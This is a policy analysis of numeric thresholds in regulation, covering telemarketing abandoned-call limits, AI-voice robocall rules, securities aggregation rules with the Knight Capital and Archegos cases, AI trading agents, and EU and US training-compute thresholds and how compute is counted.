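The FTC limits abandoned calls, which are a side effect of predictive diallers. These machines ring several households for each available salesperson because many people don't answer. When too many do, some hear silence or a click. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) treats a call as abandoned if the telemarketer doesn't connect the person to a sales representative within two seconds of the person's greeting. Telemarketers may not abandon calls, but they escape liability if they abandon no more than 3% of the calls that people answer, let the phone ring for 15 seconds or four rings, play a message naming the seller when no representative is free, and keep records showing that they met these conditions.

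Applying the 3 percent limit on abandoned calls requires counting calls, but the rule does not limit their total volume. A campaign that reaches 1,000 people may abandon 30 calls, and one that reaches ten million may abandon 300,000. The FTC wrote that the abuse of privacy gets worse as the number and frequency of telemarketing calls increase, so the percentage leaves out a factor the agency considers important.

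Until 2008, telemarketers had to meet the 3% limit on abandoned calls every day. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, asked for a longer period because the daily limit made predictive diallers impractical for short calling lists. Its complaint was statistically sound. Suppose a local newspaper reaches 100 people a day and sets its dialler to abandon 2% of calls on average. By chance alone, it will exceed 3% on about one day in seven and has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days. Over the 30 days, it reaches 3,000 people and expects to abandon 60 calls, so it is very unlikely to exceed the 90 that the limit allows.

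The FTC agreed, and the limit now applies to each 30-day period, or to the whole campaign if that is shorter. Most consumers who commented had opposed the change, and many wanted no abandoned calls at all. A police detective wrote that people who get repeated silent calls report them to the police because they believe someone they know is harassing them. Another commenter warned that an irresponsible marketer could break the rules for a month without being punished. The warning has some merit, because the newspaper in the example could use its whole allowance in one day by abandoning 90 of that day's 100 calls.

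Telemarketers also wanted to average their rate of abandoned calls across all campaigns, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then allowed under a parallel rule. They complained that nobody had defined "campaign". Connecticut's attorney general replied that averaging would let companies abandon more of their calls to the customers they valued least. A company could abandon 1% of 10,000 calls to wealthy customers and 5% of 10,000 calls to poorer ones and still average 3%. The FTC kept the limit for each campaign. The FCC has since adopted a per-campaign limit too, judging by the current text of its rule in *TCPA Tools Necessary for Compliance*.

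### AI voices and the Supreme Court

A limit on abandoned calls works only if salespeople are scarce, and software that can talk removes that scarcity. The TCPA relies on consent to regulate calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC (2024) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Its news release called them "illegal" in robocalls, but the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that such calls are legal if they meet the restrictions that already applied to recorded calls.

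The main restriction requires telemarketers to get prior written consent, unless an exemption applies. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), this holds even when a live agent controls the artificial voice to make it seem that the agent is speaking. The rule applies regardless of the number of calls, so one sales call in an AI voice without consent or an exemption breaks it. This seems right for voice cloning, since a single call imitating someone's grandchild can do great harm.

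The ruling carries less weight than when the FCC issued it. In *McLaughlin v. McKesson*, a medical practice had sued over unsolicited fax advertisements, and the parties disagreed about whether the TCPA covers faxes received through an online service. The Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2025 that an agency's interpretation of a statute does not bind district courts in civil enforcement cases. Judges must interpret the law themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Reins in Agency Power Again* concludes that the decision opens earlier FCC interpretations of the TCPA to challenge.

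A defendant can therefore ask a judge to decide afresh whether an AI voice is artificial. For a fully synthetic voice, the FCC's reading seems fairly likely to hold up in court because it matches the ordinary meaning of the word. A live agent speaking through voice software is a harder case, because a person chooses the words and the software produces only the sound. At $500 a call, a large call centre could owe millions of dollars depending on the answer.

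### Robocall totals

The other main American measure is caller authentication. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call starts adds a digital signature vouching for the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks it, roughly as DKIM does for email. Commsrisk, a trade publication critical of the policy, reported that robocalls rose after the FCC made the system mandatory, reaching about 4.75 billion in one November, the highest monthly total since the mandate. The total might have risen further without the system, so the increase doesn't prove that it failed. But the signature doesn't indicate whether anyone wants the call, and a robocaller who uses a genuine number passes the check.

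Telecompetitor's *Robocall Volume Shows Little Sign of Decreasing*, using an index from the call-blocking company YouMail, puts the total at roughly 50 to 55 billion calls a year for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a drop to 48.7 billion for the 12 months to June 2026, with volume in 2026 running about 13% below the year before, although June was the busiest month since July 2025. In October, WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reported that unwanted calls were declining but that scammers were still finding ways to make money.

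Robocall totals don't measure harm, because they include calls that people often want. Americans received about 3.9 billion robocalls in January 2026, or 125 million a day. Telecompetitor's *Robocalls Drop Month Over Month and Year Over Year in January* counts nearly 2.2 billion of them, about 57%, as telemarketing or scams. Many of the others were payment reminders and notifications.

### A hospital and a fraudster

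A threshold based on volume alone cannot stop a harmful sender while sparing a harmless one that sends more. Suppose a hospital sends 50,000 appointment reminders in a day to patients who want them, while a fraudster sends 90 messages advertising fake medicine under a real pharmacy's name. A rule that treated 5,000 messages a day as abuse would stop the hospital but miss the fraudster. Lowering the threshold to 90 would catch the fraudster, but also the hospital and many school newsletters.

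The table shows how the existing rules would treat the two if they sent emails (first two rows) or made recorded calls (third row).

| Rule | Hospital: 50,000 reminders | Fraudster: 90 messages |
|---|---|---|
| CAN-SPAM email offence | No offence, because the reminders are not commercial and deceive nobody | No offence, because there are too few messages |
| Google's sender rules | Full bulk-sender duties; fewer than 50 complaints a day | SPF or DKIM only |
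| FTC consent rule for recorded sales calls | Exempt, as healthcare | Unlawful from the first call |

The email offence does not apply to the hospital, for reasons unrelated to volume. It covers only commercial messages, which appointment reminders are not, and the hospital has neither deceived anyone nor hijacked a computer. The hospital should also meet Google's rules, because its complaint rate should be low and one-click unsubscribe is required only for marketing. Neither the offence nor Google's rules do much to stop the fraudster. Even a complaint rate might miss the 90 emails, since people who believe a message have no reason to report it until they have lost their money.

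Consent separates the two senders best, because it comes closest to measuring whether people want the message. But it does not make the fraudster easier to find, and someone already committing fraud is unlikely to ask for written permission. A consent rule can also hinder good senders, which is why the FTC exempted healthcare calls from its rule in 2008. Automated reminders had made patients more likely to follow their treatment, and the agency expected that some patients would never return a consent form. It also decided against requiring an opt-out, because a confused patient might use it and then miss a live call checking on their condition.

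In a survey that supporters of the exemption submitted, 45% of people said they would like automated healthcare calls or wouldn't mind them, 29% would prefer not to get them, and 12% would be upset. The FTC gave more weight to the fact that few healthcare providers have a reason to call any one patient, and that medical need limits how often they call.

That reasoning concerns the number of calls a household receives, not the number any one caller makes. The FTC used charities to show the difference, noting that one workplace giving campaign in Washington supported more than 3,400 of them. If each charity called a household just once a year, the household would get more than nine calls a day, and a limit on each charity's calls to that household could not be any lower without banning the calls. The FTC instead allowed professional fundraisers to make recorded calls only to a charity's members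 and previous donors, and required every call to offer a way to opt out.

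## How securities law adds up trades and holdings

Counting each sender or caller separately works badly when several of them are the same party. This problem arises constantly in securities law, because an investor can trade through a spouse, a trust, a subsidiary or a friend. Securities rules therefore define in detail whose trades and holdings count together, which makes them a good test of premise 4, that officials can attribute the total to someone. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) administers the first three rules in the table.

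| Rule | Threshold | Period | Whose acts count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(d) | More than 5% of a company's voting shares | None, because it measures a holding | People acting as a group |
| Rule 13h-1 | 2 million shares or $20 million; 20 million shares or $200 million | Calendar day; calendar month | A trader and everyone it controls |
| Rule 144 | 1% of the shares, or average weekly trading if that is greater | Any three months | A household, its trusts and companies, and people selling in concert |
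| European definition of high-frequency trading | Two messages a second in one instrument | An average | One trading firm |

### Five per cent and the "group"

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake, so that other shareholders know someone may be gaining influence. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) cut the deadline from ten days to five business days. The investor can keep buying before the deadline, so the first disclosure may show well over 5%.

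The law firm Kramer Levin explains that an owner, for this purpose, is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the stock. Groups must also disclose, so if three funds with 2% each agree to vote together to replace a company's directors, the law treats them as one owner of 6%. According to Jenner & Block's *SEC Amends Schedules 13D and 13G Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*, the 2023 changes also attribute any member's later purchases to the whole group.

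The hard part is deciding what counts as acting together. A test that is too narrow lets allies stay under 5% each by not writing down their plans, while one that is too broad might require two pension funds to file as a group because they discussed a company's climate policy. The SEC proposed changes to its rules on groups in 2022 but dropped most of them, and instead gave guidance on how the existing test applies to common kinds of contact between shareholders.

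The deadline also depends on the investor's purpose. A bank or fund manager that bought in the ordinary course of business, without trying to influence control, has until 45 days after the end of the quarter to report. If its holding is above 10% on the last day of a month, it must report within five business days after that month ends. The SEC had proposed a deadline that ran from the day the institution crossed 10%. One commenter objected that this would be especially burdensome for algorithmic traders, whose holdings change constantly, and the SEC kept the monthly measurement. An institution can therefore go above 10% and back below it within a month without triggering this duty.

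### Large traders

Rule 13h-1 counts trades instead of holdings. A trader who reaches one of the rule's thresholds must register with the SEC, receives an identification number and gives that number to every broker they use. The SEC's *Reporting by institutional investment managers of information with respect to accounts* (2015) includes the rule's text, and the broker Schwab's *The Large Trader Rule* gives the same thresholds.

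Traders may not subtract sales from purchases. Someone who buys a million shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon has traded two million and must register, even though they own none of them at the end of the day. Counting both suits a rule meant to identify active traders, whereas the 5% rule is about influence over a company.

The rule adds together the trading of everyone a person controls, and presumes that a stake of 25% or more gives control. It forbids dividing accounts to avoid registration, much as banking law forbids splitting cash deposits to avoid reporting. But because it totals trades by calendar month, someone can avoid registration by spreading trades across two months. A person who trades 1.9 million shares of a $10 stock on each of the last ten trading days of March and the first ten of April trades 38 million shares in all, but stays below every threshold.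 A rolling 30-day window would catch this trading.

Brokers must watch for customers who should have registered, but they need to consider only the trades that pass through them. A trader who buys 500,000 shares a day through each of five brokers exceeds the daily threshold, but no single broker has reason to know it. Once the trader has registered, each broker records the trader's identification number and the time with every trade, and must have the records available the next morning. The SEC can then request the records from all five brokers and add up the trades.

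### Selling slowly under Rule 144

A company that sells shares to the public generally has to register the sale and publish information about itself. Without further rules, it could avoid this by selling privately to a director, who would then resell to the public. The law treats such a go-between as an "underwriter" if they bought the shares "with a view to" distributing them. The SEC (2016) explains in a note to Rule 144 that a buyer's state of mind is difficult to establish and that relying on the circumstances of each case had led to uncertainty. The rule instead sets specific conditions, including a limit on how much the company's affiliates can sell. Affiliates are people or firms that control the company, such as a dominant shareholder, or that the company controls. Securities Law Blog's *Rule 144* (2025) describes the same kind of limit on sales over three months, based on trading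 volume over four weeks.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which 1.5 million change hands in an average week. One per cent of the shares is 1 million, so the higher weekly volume sets the limit, and an affiliate may sell 1.5 million shares in three months. That is about a thirteenth of normal trading over the period. The limit therefore rises when the market can absorb more, without anyone amending the rule, unlike a fixed number such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ operations.

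The aggregation rule covers most of the obvious ways to divide a sale. An affiliate's total includes sales by relatives who share the affiliate's home, and by any trust or company in which the household owns at least 10%. If the affiliate gives shares away, the recipient's sales normally count toward the same limit for six months. An adult daughter who lives elsewhere has her own total, unless she and the affiliate agree to coordinate their sales. A seller who meets every condition still loses the rule's protection if the sales are part of a scheme to evade registration.

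Rule 144 is a safe harbour, not strictly a trigger or a cap. A seller within the limit is certain not to be an underwriter, while a seller above it may still rely on another exemption. The rule also contains a lower trigger, which requires affiliates to notify the SEC if they plan to sell more than 5,000 shares or $50,000 worth in three months. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) scheduled a proposal for October 2026 that would make the safe harbour available in more cases.

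### Two messages a second

European law counts messages to the market, such as new orders and cancellations, whether or not they lead to a trade. A high message rate is part of the definition of high-frequency trading, and *High frequency algorithmic trading technique*, the British version of an EU provision, sets out several alternative tests for it. One test is an average of at least two messages a second in a single financial instrument.

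Two messages a second adds up to 61,200 over a trading day of eight and a half hours, far more than a person could type. The rate is therefore good evidence that a machine is trading, but it is a poor measure of the money at risk, because an order for one share counts as much as an order for a million. A daily average can also obscure short bursts. A program that sends 100 messages a second for five minutes and then stops has sent 30,000, an average of just under one a second over the whole day.

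### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Disclosure and registration help regulators identify who is trading, but they do not stop a malfunctioning trading program. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 has required brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that check orders before they reach it. These controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, including duplicates. The rule does not set the limits, so each broker chooses its own.

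The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened at a broker without such controls. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its router filled each customer's "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to various markets. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old function, unused since 2003, which the new code's settings accidentally switched on. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005 without retesting the function.

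On the morning of 1 August, the server received 212 small customer orders and sent child orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and was short another $3.15 billion, having sold shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

The average trade was for about 100 shares, so someone inspecting any one of them would have found nothing unusual. Knight checked the price of individual orders, but the check did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Rule 13h-1 would not have helped either, because it only requires a trader who passes two million shares to file a form. If Knight traded at an even pace, it passed that threshold in about 14 seconds.

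A check on either of two totals could have stopped the program. The first was the number of shares traded for each parent order, which the old function had counted. The second was the size of Knight's position. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million within a second. A position of that size, losing value at the same rate as the real one, would have lost about $140,000. A practical limit might need to be higher, since the account also held shares from ordinary business, but even a $100 million limit would have prevented most of the damage.

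Knight relied on people to watch the positions. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when volumes were high. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

A broker already has a strong reason to avoid losing $460 million, as Knight did. The later penalty was small by comparison, at $12 million according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Regulation may still be needed because Knight did not bear all the costs. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. Knight's example also suggests that a firm can neglect a cheap precaution even when it will pay for most of the harm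 itself, so strict liability alone may not be enough.

### Archegos and the missing total

A broker can apply a limit only to the activity it sees. Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's family office (a firm that invests one family's wealth), bet on a small number of companies, mostly through total return swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the bank pays the client if a share's price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to cover what it may owe. The client gets an owner's profits and losses but can't vote or sell the shares, so section 13(d) ordinarily doesn't treat the client as owning them. A fund with swaps on 4% of a company at each of five banks would have the financial interest of a 20% shareholder without having to disclose it.

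BTW Media notes that each bank could see its own positions with Archegos but had to rely on Archegos to disclose its positions with other banks. According to Caproasia, which draws on Credit Suisse's own report, Credit Suisse had a $20 billion exposure to Archegos on 24 March 2021. That evening, Archegos told the bank that it could not provide the extra collateral the bank had demanded, and that its positions across all banks came to $120 billion. Of this, $70 billion was in bets that shares would rise, and Archegos had $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money. A 14% fall in those shares would have wiped out that money, unless gains on its bets against other shares offset the loss.

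The banks lost about $10 billion in all (Hetzner, 2021). The TRADE's *The collapse of Archegos Capital Management* puts Credit Suisse's loss at $5.5 billion and Nomura's at $2.87 billion. A jury convicted Hwang and the firm's finance chief, Patrick Halligan, and a court sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison and Halligan to eight.

Credit Suisse couldn't see Archegos's total exposure, but it also failed to act on the part it could see. Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits. The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* says that the bank responded with several temporary increases, one of them $900 million. In 2017, Archegos had avoided posting more collateral by arguing that its bets against shares in one part of the bank offset its bets on shares in another. Rule 13h-1 forbids this kind of subtraction. In 2019, the bank also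 agreed to cut the standard collateral on swaps to 7.5% of exposure, after Archegos said that rival banks were offering better terms.

Competition therefore weakened the limits, and the bank accepted a huge risk for very little income. Caproasia puts its 2020 revenue from Archegos at $16 million. People at Credit Suisse ignored the limit, whereas Knight's limit failed because the software did not apply it. A gatekeeper's cap works much less well when the gatekeeper can raise it for a customer it wants to keep.

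Regulators have only partly closed the gap in disclosure. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2022) proposed treating holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares. This would not have covered Archegos, because it excluded security-based swaps, the kind of derivative Hwang used. The SEC had a separate proposal, Rule 10B-1, for large positions in those swaps. In its 2023 rule, the SEC replaced the ownership proposal with guidance. Alston & Bird (2023) lists the three cases in which a cash-settled derivative counts as ownership: when it gives the holder power over the voting or sale of the shares, when it gives a right to acquire shares, or when the holder uses it in an attempt to evade reporting.

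Paul Weiss, another law firm, concludes that typical cash-settled swaps will probably still not count toward the 5% threshold. Investors who already have to file the full disclosure form must now list their swaps on it, but those who hold only swaps still have no reason to file.

Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a plan to loosen reporting rules by raising the threshold for confidential reports by private fund advisers from $150 million under management to $1 billion. The change would not affect a firm like Archegos, because the reports were not designed for family offices, but it would leave regulators with less information about mid-sized funds.

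### AI agents that trade

An AI agent that trades through a broker is already subject to most of these rules. Rule 15c3-5 carries over best, because the broker must block an excessive order whether it comes from a person or a program. A payment company could likewise cap spending by an agent that shops or pays bills. Knight's failure suggests that the cap should work automatically, since an agent can spend a lot while its owner is reading an alert. The cap should also include pending transactions, which Knight's position limits did not. Otherwise an agent with a $1,000 limit could place ten $900 orders before the first one cleared.

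The message rate would work less well for AI agents. An agent might study a company for an hour and then place one very large order, so its trading would be fully automated but far below two messages a second.

It can also be unclear whose total an agent's trades belong to. Rule 13h-1 adds up all the accounts over which a person exercises "investment discretion", and treats employees' decisions as their employer's. Suppose a company's agent manages accounts for 50,000 customers and trades 100 shares a day in each. If the company has discretion over the accounts, it trades five million shares a day and must register. If each customer instead has discretion over their own account, no one comes close to the threshold. The rule's text does not settle who has discretion, and the answer may depend on how much the customers tell the agent to do.

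A harder case is 10,000 unrelated people whose agents all run on the same model and might react to a piece of news by selling the same company's shares within seconds. The American rules combine the trades and holdings of people who share a household, an owner or a plan, but these sellers share only software, like the employers who bought the same hiring program. A regulator could add up trades by model, but it would need to know which model placed each order, and the trade records required by Rule 13h-1 do not include that information.

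Even ordinary totals are hard to compile outside securities markets. Securities brokers know their customers' names and tax numbers, and the SEC can ask any broker for a large trader's records. If an agent buys concert tickets through 40 accounts on six websites, its records are split among six companies, perhaps under 40 email addresses, and no regulator can routinely combine them. Giving each agent's owner an identification number, like a large trader's, would help only if the companies checked who the owner was. Such checks are incomplete even in finance. The SEC's agenda lists July 2027 for its next proposal on requiring investment advisers to verify their customers' identities.

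## Training-compute thresholds and how compute is counted

A training run is usually easier to attribute than purchases made through 40 accounts, because one company plans the run, pays for the chips and knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. Premise 4, that officials can attribute the total to someone, therefore holds well for training compute, whether or not compute is a good way to identify dangerous models.

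A compute threshold applies to the total compute used to train a single model over its lifetime, not to a developer's total across all its models. A developer that trains two separate models with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ altogether, but neither model passes the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two methods. The first uses the model's design:

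C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (mostly the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, counting a text again each time the model trains on it. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP.

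For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on more than about 16.7 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, and 17 trillion would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and P should count only those. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, using the full trillion would overstate its compute twentyfold.

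The second method uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that peak they achieve. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would finish the 15-trillion-token run in 26 days and, if they kept running, pass 10²⁵ operations on the thirtieth day.

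The two methods can disagree. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. At the extreme, this repeats the whole forward pass, so the chips do 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The Commission lets developers exclude this repeated work. A developer that measured all the computation its chips did, without subtracting the repeated work, would get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 15-trillion-token run and wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

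### The thresholds compared

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* links the high thresholds in American state bills to Executive Order 14110, which required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations until its revocation in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text of California's law. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), New York's RAISE Act adopted the same number when legislators amended it in March 2026. Illinois followed in July, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. South Korea's AI Basic Act also bases safety duties on cumulative training compute, but leaves the number to a presidential decree.

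| Rule | Number | What counts | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10²³ FLOP, plus a test of what the model generates | Compute that directly updates the model | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Same dates; the guidelines are not binding |
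| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Report at release, incident reports; a published safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Closely similar to California | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect January 2027 |
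| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | As in California | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Set by decree | Cumulative training compute | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring | In force since January 2026 |

In the American laws, a separate revenue test decides which developers are "large".

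The EU's compute threshold did not change in 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones duties for high-risk AI systems but does not amend Article 51, which contains the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Enforcement, however, has changed. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

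The gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ is large in practice. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and far fewer are above 10²⁶. A developer with the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need almost ten months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU counts only floating-point ones. A developer could therefore lower its EU total by moving part of its training to integer arithmetic, without doing less computation. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, regardless of their numerical precision.

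### A presumption that developers can dispute

The AI Act defines the "high-impact capabilities" presumed above 10²⁵ operations as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. A developer planning the 17-trillion-token run would therefore have to give notice before training started. A developer planning to use 15 trillion tokens would not have to give notice then, but would have to keep tracking its total compute while it developed the model.

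When it notifies the Commission, a developer can argue that its model does not belong in the class. It has the burden of proof and may submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

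The standard for this argument changes every year as "the most advanced models" improve. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model barely passes 10²⁵ today, with benchmark scores well behind the leaders, seems to have a fair chance of winning. The European threshold is therefore less rigid than the American ones. California and Illinois define a frontier model by the compute threshold alone, with no procedure for showing that a particular model is unremarkable.

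The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The 10²³ criterion helps determine whether a model is general-purpose at all, and it applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. It is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ operations exceeds it but isn't general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the number after deciding that its examples below 10²³ were academic and non-profit research models that the Act should not cover.

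The criterion derives from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters, but a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. Among the Commission's reference models, one with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10²² operations, which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it, because it trained on 11 times as many tokens.

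### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary further training leaves P in the first formula unchanged, so it passes this threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training. For the model with 15 trillion training tokens, that is more than five trillion. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large at present, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers as exceptional.

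If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Most original models used more compute than their threshold, so this fallback is usually stricter, and a modifier gains little by not asking for the figure.

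The one-third rule appears to leave a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the finished model has used 1.05 × 10²⁵. The second company added less than a third of the original total, so it is not a provider under the test, and the first company did not carry out the extra training. Neither clearly has to notify the Commission. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate the model, or decline to apply the test because it is only indicative, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

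California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. SB 53 covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model, which probably leaves out a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably has the same effect but is less explicit about whose computing power counts.

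### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table compares the Commission's more specific guidance with SB 53.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model count; generated attempts not mentioned | Counts |
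| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and safety tests | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Training of models merged into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training of a "teacher" model | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Whether fine-tuning counts toward the threshold may depend on when it happens. The Act's preamble refers to activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission treats everything the provider does after the main pre-training run as development of the same model, including work after release, and tells providers to monitor compute throughout. On that reading, a model released at 9 × 10²⁴ could cross the threshold a year later through updates. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret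 the Act.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Generating each token of an attempt takes one forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per parameter. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model, already at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, generates four trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best one trillion. The training adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴. Counting the 8 × 10²³ FLOP used to generate the attempts would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵.

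This model therefore crosses the European threshold only if the attempts count. They probably do, since the model could not have improved without them and the Commission already counts discarded synthetic data. But the guidelines don't mention the attempts, and they expressly exclude training the "reward models" that score them. SB 53 names reinforcement learning but doesn't specify which parts of it count.

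The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from everything else online. That makes sense for data that others generated, but a developer knows what it generated itself. As written, the exclusion seems to let a developer reduce its compute total by publishing its synthetic data before training on it.

Failed experiments don't count if they contribute only what the researchers learn from them. Restarted runs are harder to count. If training goes wrong in the third week, the developer may go back to a copy of the model saved a week earlier. Under the general rule, the lost week of computation should not count, because the weights it updated were discarded. But a developer that calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time will include that week unless it subtracts it.

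The guidelines count the original models' training compute when models are merged, but not when one is distilled from another. If a developer averages the weights of two models that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. In distillation, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher". A student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations stays under the threshold even if its teacher took 10²⁶, although private text that the teacher generates for the student counts as synthetic data. Excluding the teacher's training compute keeps the calculation simple, particularly when the teacher belongs to another company, but it leaves out what may be the main source of the student's ability.

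### Relying on the developer's figures

Rijo calls compute "easy to count and hard to fake". It is mostly easy to count, apart from the cases above, but it is doubtful that it is hard to fake, because under each of these laws the developer calculates its own total.

In the EU, a developer may estimate training compute by any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, and the guidelines don't specify whether it should notify the Commission to be safe. If the chips in the earlier example ran at 45% utilisation instead of 40%, the 26-day run would come to 1.01 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

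Outsiders can check a model's compute total only if its developer publishes details such as the number of parameters, training tokens and chip hours. The Commission estimated the compute of its eight reference models this way, and some of those details came from the models' public documentation.

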